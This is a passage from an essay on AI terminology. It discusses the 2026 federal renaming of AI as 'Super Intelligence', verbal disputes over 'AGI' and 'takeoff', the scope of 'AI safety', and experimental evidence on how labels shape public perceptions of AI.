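The order also required Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a legal definition of Super Intelligence. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he had 60 days, so the draft was due on 28 November. Kratsios was to send it to the President, but only Congress could make it law. Eight days after the deadline, Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the term's meaning.

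In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the law firm Wiley expected the draft to build on a speech Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He praised AI's promise for growth and science, and argued against new international bodies that might hold it back. His views on how to govern AI don't settle which machines the term “Super Intelligence” should cover.

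If drafters kept the borrowed definition, a spam filter would count as Super Intelligence. A definition limited to the most capable systems would match the name better, but agencies would then need a word for all the other systems, and the order forbids them to use "artificial intelligence". Congress could also define Super Intelligence as a special kind of artificial intelligence, but that would bring back the old term.

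### Who uses the new name

Agencies changed their websites unevenly, but some changed them completely. On 2 October, Inside the Suits found 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on AI.gov, the government's main AI website. By 29 October, the site was titled "SI.gov" and no longer contained "AI". The White House menu had also changed from "Lead the World in AI" to "Lead the World in SI", though one link to "AI.Gov" remained.

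Other agencies were slower or made mistakes. According to Newsroom America, the Pentagon still used the old vocabulary when it announced a new project the day after the order, and the Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word. Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for its detention centres. The National Institutes of Health put up banners warning visitors that they might see both terms.

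Giella found that officials were mostly complying by December, but some pages still mixed the names. The State Department described Pax Silica, a programme to strengthen the AI supply chain, as its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times further down the page. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. One was "AI-extended Interfacial Separations", whose acronym, AXIS, depends on the "A" in "AI".

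The White House sometimes applied the new name to the past. Its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), referred to the previous administration's "SI policies", according to Inside the Suits, although that administration had called the subject AI. But the fact sheet kept the title of "America's AI Action Plan". Anyone searching government records in ten years will need to search for both names and remember that "SI" in a 2026 document may refer to a policy from 2023.

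The government gave new institutions the name from the start. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that it would include the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary. Its leader is the Director of National Intelligence, whose title uses "intelligence" to mean information about foreign threats, so someone new to the subject could easily mistake the force for an elite spy agency.

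The order does not bind the states or Congress. On 30 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued his own order, writing that state agencies would go on saying "artificial intelligence", whatever new name Washington adopted. On 1 December Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives from California, predicted that from 2027 Congress would not call AI "SI" either, except for an advanced language model that had reached, or come close to, "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu was therefore objecting to the order's use of the term and defending a meaning close to Bostrom's.

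Companies were divided over using the new name. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the White House meeting on the day of the order. Jensen Huang of Nvidia used the new name repeatedly, and when he slipped and said "AI" he promised, "I am going to get good at this." Elon Musk also corrected himself, while some other executives kept saying "AI". Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Some company representatives told Lawler privately that they would say "SI" to the President and the federal government, and others doubted that the term would catch on anywhere else.

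### The case for the name

Trump's main argument is that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He called it "a fake word" on the day he signed the order, and in December he was still arguing that "It's not artificial, it's super." The 1955 proposal used "artificial" to mean made by people. But the word can also suggest an inferior imitation, as in artificial leather, so Trump is partly right about its connotations. Someone who takes it that way might underestimate what AI can do.

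The replacement solves this problem by dropping "artificial", the word that indicates where the intelligence comes from. "Super" describes only how great the intelligence is, so nothing in "Super Intelligence" indicates that it refers to machines. If the aim were only to avoid the suggestion of fakery, "machine intelligence" would have done that without making a claim about ability.

Supporters do want to make a claim about ability. Guy Zidkia, chief executive of mylo AI, told Newsweek that industry was moving from specialised algorithms towards more versatile systems, and that the new name reflected this shift. Yet he defined superintelligence as surpassing the best human minds in virtually every field and called it the next stage of AI, so by his definition the order applies the name of a future stage to existing systems.

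A supporter could answer that names don't have to be accurate. "Artificial intelligence" was an ambitious name for a field that had no intelligent machines in 1955, so people who accept that name can't reject "Super Intelligence" just because it exaggerates. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the old name was neutral. However, the researchers of 1955 were naming a goal, while Trump presents his term as a description and makes a claim that can be false when he calls it "a much more accurate term".

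In a *60 Minutes* interview on CBS in November, Trump explained that he says "SI" because "it really is super intelligence". If we substitute the order's definition, as we did with the definitions of "hallucination" and "alignment", this means only that AI really is AI. The remark is substantial only if "super" has its ordinary meaning or the listener thinks of Bostrom's. This resembles what LaCroix and colleagues call glosslighting, but Trump has not retreated to the narrow definition when challenged, and he seems to mean "super" quite literally.

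### The case against it

Critics see the name as promotion. Lawler reported that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared that public hostility to AI and data centres would slow the technology down, and described the new label as part of an effort to change the public narrative about AI. Huang had started to call data centres "super intelligence factories". People also choose good names to sell things, so a promotional motive would not show that the name is bad. But it is a reason to check whether the name describes the technology better than "AI" does, and the breadth of the order's definition suggests that it doesn't.

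The new name could also backfire, because a machine that is better than people can sound more frightening than one that is artificial. Trump remarked that it "might be too super" at times. The name also soon took on a political meaning. Trump described people who kept saying "artificial intelligence" as "the enemy" and publicly asked when *The Wall Street Journal* would switch. People who hear "SI" in a meeting with officials may now learn more about the speaker's loyalties than about the technology.

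The other main criticism is that the government took a word that people were already using. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer that Defense One published six days before the order, called it "an existing term of art". Researchers and legislators need to distinguish a system far beyond human ability from AI in general, and the distinction now depends on a space and two capital letters. Writers can easily drop these, as the Federal Trade Commission did, and listeners can't hear them. The Marine Corps University article that treats superintelligence as another name for AGI adds to the confusion, because agencies don't have to revise what they have already published. The word can therefore mean a hypothetical machine on one part of the federal government's website and a customer service chatbot on another.

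Switching to a term such as "artificial superintelligence" may not help, because readers who have learned that "Super Intelligence" means AI may assume the two terms mean the same thing. Meta and Microsoft had also weakened the word before the order by applying it to personal assistants and specialised tools.

The change in terminology may create practical problems even for people with no interest in hypothetical machines. Wiley warned that federal terminology might diverge from that of state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance programmes. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, also saw a difficulty for people who manage such programmes, although the legal definitions had not changed. A company that sells the same software to California and to the Pentagon may have to call it "AI" in one set of documents and "SI" in the other, and explain to its auditors that both terms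 refer to the same product.

### A ban on superintelligence, read two ways

At the start of December, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. If a legislator wrote the ban as a one-sentence bill, "No person may build or operate superintelligence," its scope would depend on the meaning of "superintelligence."

| System | Bostrom's meaning | The order's meaning |
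|---|---|---|
| A spam filter that learns from examples | Legal | Illegal |
| A chess program that beats every human | Legal | Illegal |
| A leading language model of late 2026 | Probably legal, though people would argue about it | Illegal |
| A future machine far better than people at nearly everything, working towards goals that people set | Illegal | Illegal |
| The same machine, working towards goals of its own | Illegal | Arguably legal |

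On Bostrom's reading, the bill might not prohibit anything yet built, but on the order's reading it would shut down most of the software industry. The last row is odder still, because the statute covers systems that act on "human-defined objectives" and so might not cover a machine that chose its own goals. Supporters of a ban fear that kind of machine most. A lawyer could reply that the developers defined an objective when they trained the machine, and a court might well agree.

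A competent drafter would avoid all this by defining the term in the bill. Courts would then follow that definition, and the President's order would not change it. An October 2025 open statement calling for a prohibition took a similar precaution by describing superintelligence in its preamble as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

The confusion is more likely in public argument, where nobody attaches a definition. On 6 November, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)". A voter could consistently agree with both this statement and Sanders's demand, though they appear to contradict each other, by welcoming the AI that exists and wanting to prohibit machines that far surpass everyone. Trump and Sanders no doubt disagree about a good deal of AI policy, but these two sentences are a poor guide to how much. Sanders's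 wording suggests that he doesn't use "superintelligence" to mean all AI, since banning all AI would leave no advanced AI to pause.

### Ten weeks of renaming by authority

The clearest result so far is that an order can change official writing quickly when the people who give it control the text. The term "AI" disappeared from AI.gov within a month. Speech changed less reliably, even among senior officials. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "AI" in an interview four days after Trump signed the order, according to Newsroom America.

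These changes are weak evidence that the word's meaning has shifted, because an official who types "SI" to follow the rules may still think "AI". Voluntary uses are more informative. Michael Dell advertised "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence" the day after the order, and Musk wrote "Super Intelligence (fka [formerly known as] AI)". But both run large companies that benefit from good relations with the White House, so their usage would be better evidence if it continued under a president who disliked the term.

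Ten weeks is also too short to show whether the name will last. A later president could reverse the order with another one, and Congress has not written the term into law. Similarly, a year after Trump renamed the Department of Defense, it calls itself the Department of War, but its legal name is still the Department of Defense until Congress changes it.

Usage outside government is harder to judge, because news reports about the renaming have to mention the new term, which makes it look more popular than it is. A better test would be how often people write "SI" when they are discussing something other than the renaming, such as a hospital's new scanner or a student's essay. In the tenth week, Lieu and Sanders were still using "superintelligence" for something beyond ordinary AI, and Newsweek's explanation of the word began with a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities.

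## Would new words end the disagreements?

Templeton wanted a better word than "singularity", Arnold wanted a replacement for "slow takeoff", and Trump wanted one for "AI". They objected to those particular words, but there is also a general argument for coining new terms. Some disputes about advanced AI are partly verbal, because people use one word for several things. If each thing had its own word, people could see which disagreements were only about words, and the rest would be easier to settle.

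There is good evidence that some of these disputes are partly about what words mean. But people can identify that part without coining new terms, and the rest of the disagreement may still be very hard to settle, especially if money or rights depend on how a word is used.

### How much of the dispute is verbal?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) from philosophy, computer science and linguistics wrote that generally intelligent AI systems exist "by reasonable standards", as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reported. According to Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, they took general intelligence to require breadth and depth of ability, but not perfection. Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that they had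 redefined AGI, and that people who announce its arrival confuse success at particular tasks with intelligence.

The complaint about redefinition is about the word "AGI", and it has only limited historical support because definitions have differed widely since Goertzel and his colleagues revived the term. The complaint about tasks is at least partly factual. A system that has only learned to do well at familiar tasks should fail at unfamiliar ones, and researchers can test whether it does.

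However, people can have either a verbal or a substantive dispute over the same sentence, such as "AGI is already here." David Chalmers makes this point in *Verbal Disputes* (2011) with an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to the opposite side, and onlookers argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. If the onlookers agree about how the man and the squirrel moved, their dispute is verbal. A dispute over the same sentence would be substantive if they disagreed about whether the animal was a squirrel or a mouse.

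Separate words for the meanings of "AGI" would therefore help with some disagreements more than others. Two engineers who agree about everything a model can do might have nothing left to argue about, but two who expect different things from it would still disagree.

### Chalmers's method of elimination

It is often hard to tell whether two people mean the same thing by a word, because few people can define the words they use. Chalmers therefore suggests a method that doesn't require definitions:

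1. The parties stop using the disputed term, along with any obvious synonyms.
2. They look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and whose truth or falsity is part of what they were originally arguing about.
3. If they find one, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If they can't, the dispute was probably only about the word.

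There is a rough test for whether the new disagreement is part of the old one. If the parties came to agree on whether the new sentence was true or false, they should reach the same verdict on the old one. If the new sentence contains another suspicious word, they can bar that word too and start again.

Two people who disagree about whether a man is a murderer usually disagree about something else too, such as whether he stabbed the victim. Two astronomers who agree about Pluto's size, orbit and neighbours may have nothing left to disagree about except whether to call it a planet.

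The method can fail when people have no other words for what they disagree about. In a language whose only moral term was "good", speakers who gave up that term couldn't express a moral disagreement, though they might still have one. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English. "Conscious" may be one of them, so two people who can't say how they differ without using it may still disagree about whether a chatbot has experiences.

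A variation of the method suits disputes about what something is. Suppose one person uses the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI, which is about valuable work, and another uses Chollet's, which is about learning new skills. They can call these AGI₁ and AGI₂, then ask whether a given system is either of them and which matters more for jobs or safety. If they agree on the answers but still argue about which one is *really* AGI, Chalmers thinks they are arguing about usage, which seldom matters unless they are studying language. The subscripts are new terms in a sense, but people only need to remember them during the conversation.

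*Taboo Your Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives similar advice, inspired by a party game in which players have to convey a word such as "baseball" without saying it or related words such as "bat". Two people might argue about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. If they can't say "sound", one will say that the tree causes vibrations in the air and the other that nobody hears it, and they may find that they agree.

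Barring a word can also reveal a disagreement that nobody had noticed. Yudkowsky guessed that if a group of futurists were asked whether artificial intelligence would arrive within thirty years, at least half would say yes and congratulate themselves on their consensus. But if they had to describe what they expected to see, without words like "computers" or "think", they might turn out to expect quite different things.

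He also warned readers not to invent a replacement word. People who agree that "powerful AI" is coming can misunderstand one another as easily as people who agree about "artificial intelligence". But descriptions are long, so this advice is better for finding out what people mean than for writing a book about it. A writer who has to distinguish two things in every paragraph will eventually need a short name for each, but by then will already know what each name should refer to.

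### "AGI is already here", without "AGI"

Suppose after the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Maya says AGI is here and Tom says it isn't. They agree to stop using "AGI", "general intelligence" and "human-level", and each lists what Astra can do.

Maya and Tom start with published results that they both accept. Wu's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a test of very hard mathematics but only 41.4% on one that resembles real office procedures. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that Astra could work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only for about 70 minutes at 80%. Maya and Tom then sort their other beliefs.

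| Statement | Maya | Tom | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra can solve very hard mathematical problems | True | True | Agreement |
| It is unreliable at long office tasks | True | True | Agreement |
| It could run a small shop for a year without a person rescuing it | True | False | Factual dispute |
| By 2028 a similar system will be able to do most office jobs | True | False | Factual dispute |
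| Firms should be free to replace staff with a cheaper system that makes more mistakes | True | False | Difference of values |

They could investigate the question about the shop by giving Astra one to run. Tom already has some evidence on his side, since Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco whose AI manager fell behind on the rent and lost $62,000 in four months. Maya can answer that Astra might do better. The forecast about office jobs will take longer to check, but they can agree now on what would count as a correct prediction. More evidence about Astra may not settle the last row, because Maya and Tom may agree about how many mistakes the system makes but disagree about who should bear the consequences.

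Chalmers's rough test shows whether the shop was part of their original argument. If Astra's failure would make Maya give up her claim, and its success would make Tom accept it, they were already arguing partly about the shop. If Maya would still call Astra AGI after it went bankrupt, the shop is a separate disagreement.

Maya and Tom may have to bar the word "Astra" too. Astra got two very different ARC-AGI scores, depending on the software it ran with. Wu points out that the lower score is closer to a measure of the model alone, while the higher one measures a whole system built around it. If Maya uses "Astra" to mean the system and Tom uses it to mean the model, they could have a second verbal dispute within the first.

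Huxiu argues that the disagreement proves AGI hasn't arrived, because a system that had crossed the threshold would have ended it. This doesn't follow, because people who agreed about every fact in the table could still disagree about where the threshold was, and a more capable system wouldn't necessarily change that.

Sometimes the practical question doesn't depend on the word. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026), published the day after Astra launched, argued that Astra could make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete without satisfying every definition of AGI, so teachers shouldn't wait for a consensus. Bauschard also called Astra "Proto-AGI", but the term adds little to his own description of Astra as a major advance in using computers and learning quickly that hadn't shown robust ability across the full range of real life.

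### Exact replacements and Strawson's objection

The case for a new term is better if it comes with an exact definition. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept with an exact one "explication". According to Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, Carnap wanted the new concept to meet four conditions to a sufficient degree:

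- **Similarity:** people can use it in most cases where they used the old one.
- **Exactness:** it has explicit rules of use.
- **Fruitfulness:** it helps people formulate general laws.
- **Simplicity:** it is no more complicated than it needs to be.

Carnap's example replaces "warmer", which depends on how things feel, with "temperature", which depends on thermometers. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, and physicists can use temperature to state laws about gases. An explication doesn't require a new word, though. When astronomers found an object more massive than Pluto in the outer solar system and couldn't say whether it was a tenth planet, they kept the word "planet" and redefined it.

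Two of the measures of "takeoff" look like attempts at explication. Christiano's rule uses the order in which slower and faster doublings of world output occur, and Davidson's measure uses the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do.

| Condition | Christiano's rule | Davidson's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Partial. It gives no result if AI seizes control before output doubles | Partial. It leaves out AI's effects on society |
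| Exactness | High, although output figures arrive late and need revision | Lower, because people must agree on what the tasks are and when AI can do them |
| Fruitfulness | Good. Historians can apply a version of it to past growth | Good. It fits into a model that gives probabilities |
| Simplicity | High | Fairly high |

P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, objected in 1963 that explication can "change the subject". He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Pinder explains the objection with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Neither seems wrong, yet the plate can't be both warm and cold. If they talk about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer will show who is mistaken. But this doesn't explain why neither of them seemed wrong.

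Something similar can happen with "takeoff". Suppose an official asks how much warning people will have before AI escapes human control, and a forecaster replies that output will probably double in four years before it doubles in one. The forecaster has given an exact answer to a different question. Kokotajlo objected to measuring output for much the same reason.

Carnap compared ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many purposes but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs thin slices uses a special instrument, and nobody calls that evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. But Patrick Maher, a later defender of explication, pointed out that the bacteriologist wasn't trying to solve a problem about pocketknives, whereas Strawson was discussing people who want to understand an ordinary concept.

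Like the bacteriologist, most people who ask about takeoff want to know what will happen, not what "takeoff" ordinarily means. They have no reason to object to a concept just because it is new, but they do if it measures something they weren't asking about. Pinder also points out that Strawson's charge applies only if the exact concept completely replaces the vague one. Economists can use Christiano's rule in their models while everyone else keeps "takeoff" as a name for the general subject.

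No single measure is likely to replace all the uses of "takeoff". Chalmers recommends starting with the roles people want a concept to play, then finding what can play each one. A government planning for emergencies needs to know how many months it will have, while a historian comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution needs growth rates.

### When the word itself is worth fighting over

The argument for coining new words assumes that people would willingly give up a word once they understood that they were using it differently from one another. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, explain why they might not. Suppose two cooks taste the same chili, and one calls it spicy while the other says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and each may be right by their own standard. But they have to decide whether to add more spice,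 and if they agree to call the chili spicy, they won't add any. They are negotiating how to use the word by using it, without mentioning definitions. Plunkett and Sundell call this metalinguistic negotiation.

The choice of definition matters more with "torture". The United Nations definition covers severe suffering inflicted to obtain information or to punish, while the US Justice Department once required pain as intense as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important bodily function. Waterboarding could be torture under the UN's definition but not under the Justice Department's. A philosopher could label the two meanings torture₁ and torture₂, but people would still have to decide which one the law against torture prohibits. Chalmers accepts this. He calls such disputes verbal but not *merely* verbal, and gives disputes over contracts as another example.

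Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once depended on the term "AGI". Suppose a law required a licence for any AGI, and legislators changed the term to "highly capable general model" to end arguments about it. Companies would argue just as hard about "highly capable", because the licence would depend on it. If the law set a numerical threshold instead, they would lobby over the number. That could still be an improvement, because the argument would happen before the law took effect and everyone would know the result, but the improvement would come from the threshold, not the new name.

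People also argue over words that confer prestige. Plunkett and Sundell discuss a sports radio debate about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Everyone knew how fast he was, but they disagreed about whether a horse could receive that honour. The people who built Astra may similarly want it to count as AGI because that is what they set out to build. A more precise name for what Astra can do won't satisfy them if the name carries no prestige.

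This theory doesn't explain every dispute about values. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two people can disagree about whether waterboarding is wrong without caring whether it is called torture. Plunkett and Sundell themselves distinguish the topic of a dispute from the reason for having it. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to choose a car. If people are arguing over what "AGI" means because they disagree about who should need a licence, arguing about licences may be quicker.

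### Repairing "AI safety"

People who dislike how others use a word can also try to repair it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, want to keep the term "AI safety" but change how researchers apply it. They criticise two usages:

- The Catastrophic Conception restricts AI safety mainly or entirely to catastrophes that future systems might cause, such as human extinction.
- The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude work that doesn't use an engineer's methods, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power.

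They prefer what they call the Safety Conception, on which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. This definition includes work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy, but excludes some ethical work, such as research on whether an AI system's authority is legitimate or how AI could help people flourish.

Many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that these researchers often don't act on it. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, defined the field broadly and then added that it was particularly concerned with existential risks.

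Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge each conception by whether it explains what the field's typical projects have in common and whether it helps reduce harm. On the first point, they observe that much of the field's technical work applies to harms of every size. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training data contained such things. On the second, they worry that a narrow conception keeps useful people out. Two papers might report similar experiments on existing models, but only the one that mentions future catastrophes would count as AI safety. A company could also talk about distant catastrophes while resisting regulation of its current products.

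The most serious objection is that a broader field might do less to prevent catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect it wouldn't.

This reply depends on how they set up the comparison. They imagine a community that follows the Safety Conception and ranks projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent. Any community that could do this well would be effective, whatever it called its work. Real funders would have to compare biased hiring software, whose effects they can measure, with a catastrophe whose probability nobody knows, and they might favour the work that shows results sooner. Similarly, a hospital might set aside money for disasters because everyday needs would otherwise use it up. The argument for bringing the two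 groups of researchers together is more convincing than the argument that they need a single set of priorities.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject the option of keeping "AI safety" for the whole field and calling the work on catastrophes "AGI safety", a term some researchers already use. They oppose any separate discipline devoted only to existential risk, whatever its name, because the boundary would still determine who reads whose papers, who receives funding and which experts politicians consult. They say they aren't interested in terminology for its own sake, so this is another negotiation over a word that affects who gets resources.

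That explains why people whom a word excludes may prefer to repair it rather than replace it. If researchers who study bias invented a new name for their work, they would leave to others the conferences, grants and government institutes that already use the name "AI safety". But repairing a term means that readers have to work out whether an older document used it in its narrower sense, and that people who prefer that sense have to be persuaded to change.

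### In defence of vagueness

A vague word can also help people work together. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer described how this happens in a 1989 study of a zoology museum at Berkeley in the early twentieth century. The museum depended on professional scientists, amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators, who had quite different aims. They could cooperate without agreeing on what the museum was for because they shared what Star and Griesemer called boundary objects, such as specimens and maps of California. Each group could use these in its own way, but they were stable enough for everyone to recognise them as the same things.

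A loosely defined term can similarly let people work together before they agree on what it means. According to Huxiu, the researchers who discussed the name "AGI" in the early 2000s wanted to return to AI's original ambition, and the name was later used for a book and, from 2006, a series of workshops. If they had first insisted on one exact definition of intelligence, they might have kept arguing about it and never held the workshops. Under the name "AI safety", a privacy lawyer and someone who fears human extinction might likewise attend the same meeting and find that they want the same audits.

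Defenders of precision can reply that the cooperation may rest on a misunderstanding. If the lawyer and the person who fears extinction sign a joint letter in favour of funding "AI safety", each may later discover that the other wants to spend the money on something else. The museum's groups had less of this problem because each knew that the others had different purposes. A good test is whether people would still cooperate if they all said what they meant by the word, in which case its vagueness saves them an unnecessary argument.

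Vagueness also causes more trouble when an action depends on whether a term applies. Researchers can hold a conference on AGI every year without agreeing on what it is, but two companies whose contract changes when AGI arrives need a way to decide whether it has.

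## What experiments show about the effect of names

Many complaints about these terms are predictions about readers. Arnold expected "slow takeoff" to mislead policymakers, Amodei thought a science-fiction tone made people take claims less seriously, and LaCroix and colleagues feared that "hallucination" would suggest a mind. None of them ran an experiment. Other researchers have changed the words in a text or question and compared the answers. Their results suggest that a name can affect people a good deal when they know nothing else about the thing named, but much less when they have other information about it.

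### Labels on their own

Researchers have described decision-making software to the public as an "algorithm", a "computer program" and "artificial intelligence", among other names. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) compared ten of these names in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*. They recruited 397 native English speakers, mostly in Britain, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person saw one randomly chosen name and rated the software it referred to, with no description of what the software did.

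The name accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed, 36% in how tangible, 18% in how competent and 11% in how complex. "Artificial intelligence" seemed more complex than "computer", more capable than "algorithm" and more human-like than most of the other names. Some of these differences may just show that people understood the words, since they can touch a computer but not a statistical model.

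The names had no detectable effect when people compared the software with humans at 13 tasks. On a scale from 1 (worse than a human) to 5 (better), every other name scored within 0.14 points of "artificial intelligence". The task mattered far more than the name. People rated the software 1.73 points lower at diagnosing mental illness than at identifying faces. Langer and colleagues suspected that the comparison led people to treat every name as meaning "not a human".

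In a second experiment, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. Either a machine chose which part of a factory's equipment he should check, or it judged his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. The text called the machine by one of six names, or replaced it with "a manager". People then rated fairness and trust from 1 to 7, and the averages for the six names fell within these ranges:

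| Rating | Choosing Chris's work | Judging Chris's work |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 5.56 to 5.91 | 3.00 to 4.05 |
| Trust | 4.60 to 5.28 | 2.48 to 3.67 |

A different name could therefore change the average rating by about a point when the machine judged Chris, but by less when it only assigned him work. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the highest ratings for judging work and the lowest for assigning it.

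Langer and colleagues repeated part of an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee, which found no significant difference in how much people trusted an algorithm and a manager to assign work. They got the same result when they called the system a "robot" or a "computer program", but not when they called it "artificial intelligence" or used Lee's own word, "algorithm". They concluded that the choice of name can determine whether a replication succeeds. This may be right, but each group had only about 45 people, so by chance one comparison could reach statistical significance and another narrowly miss it.

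These ratings also predate ChatGPT, and "artificial intelligence" is probably much more familiar now. Nobody had to rely on a real machine, so the experiments show what people said about trust but not how they would have acted.

### Words inside a longer text

Langer and colleagues thought that names might matter less if people were also told how a system worked. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of wording, but gave their readers more information. The researchers edited seven or eight pages of ordinary articles about language models or recommendation systems into two versions, one that described the software in human terms and one that avoided such terms. In the first version, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the second, nobody understands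 "the mechanisms behind them".

Hou and colleagues had 718 American participants for these texts, after excluding people who did badly on a reading test. Before and after reading, each person answered questions on subjects such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. The researchers compared the changes in the two groups' answers using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means that the data are ten times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can also provide evidence that there is no effect worth mentioning.

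With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, there was weak evidence of an effect on one outcome, whether AI could match human teachers.

A further 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society as much less positive (Bayes factor about 147,000), so a single reading session can change opinions. They also lost confidence in safety testing, but this result is less secure because the questions about testing changed between the two surveys and the analysis had no comparison group.

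This is evidence against the idea that human-sounding words in one article will noticeably change readers' views on AI policy. It is weaker evidence against LaCroix and colleagues' concern about "hallucination", because Hou and colleagues didn't ask participants whether language models perceive or understand anything. Participants also had years to encounter such language before the study, and one carefully edited text may not undo that. Hou and colleagues warn that repeated exposure could have effects that a single session can't detect.

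### "AI" and "Super Intelligence" in polls

Ten weeks after Trump's order, nobody seemed to have published an experiment that randomly assigned people to questions about either "artificial intelligence" or "Super Intelligence". Experts and pollsters had produced only indirect evidence.

In Trump's online poll, "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence", according to eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), but the voters were self-selected. The same article quotes Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor, who thought that if "artificial" already frightened people, "super" would worry them far more, a prediction that would be easy to test.

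We have better evidence about which name people use. EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026) reports that CNN's Harry Enten found more Google searches for "artificial intelligence" than for "super intelligence" in all 50 states. Similarly, in a YouGov poll about the renaming of the Department of Defense, reported in the Miami Herald's *Department of War?*, 72% of respondents said they were more likely to use the old name and 18% the new one. But people can keep using an old name out of habit, whatever they think of the new one.

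*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters said in October that they opposed companies building superintelligent AI. This figure doesn't show how much the word "superintelligent" affected their answers. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask a second group the same question about "very advanced AI".

An experiment on Trump's term would also have to separate the name from its author, because people who reacted badly to "Super Intelligence" might be reacting to him. eNCA cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 58% of voters were dissatisfied with his approach to AI and 25% were satisfied. The experimenters could tell only half of each group where the name came from and compare the answers.

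### Two descriptions, 69 years apart

The best-known example of wording affecting experts' answers comes from an AI Impacts survey (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). In autumn 2023, the researchers surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They asked 1,714 when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked another 774 about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first milestone by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

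These years come from an average of the researchers' forecasts, though people often wrongly describe them as the median answers. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's pairs, showing how the probability rose over time, and then averaged the curves. If three researchers' curves stood at 90%, 45% and 15% in a given year, the combined forecast for that year would be 50%.

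The gap had also appeared in two earlier surveys. In the first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers estimated a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years.

| Year of survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

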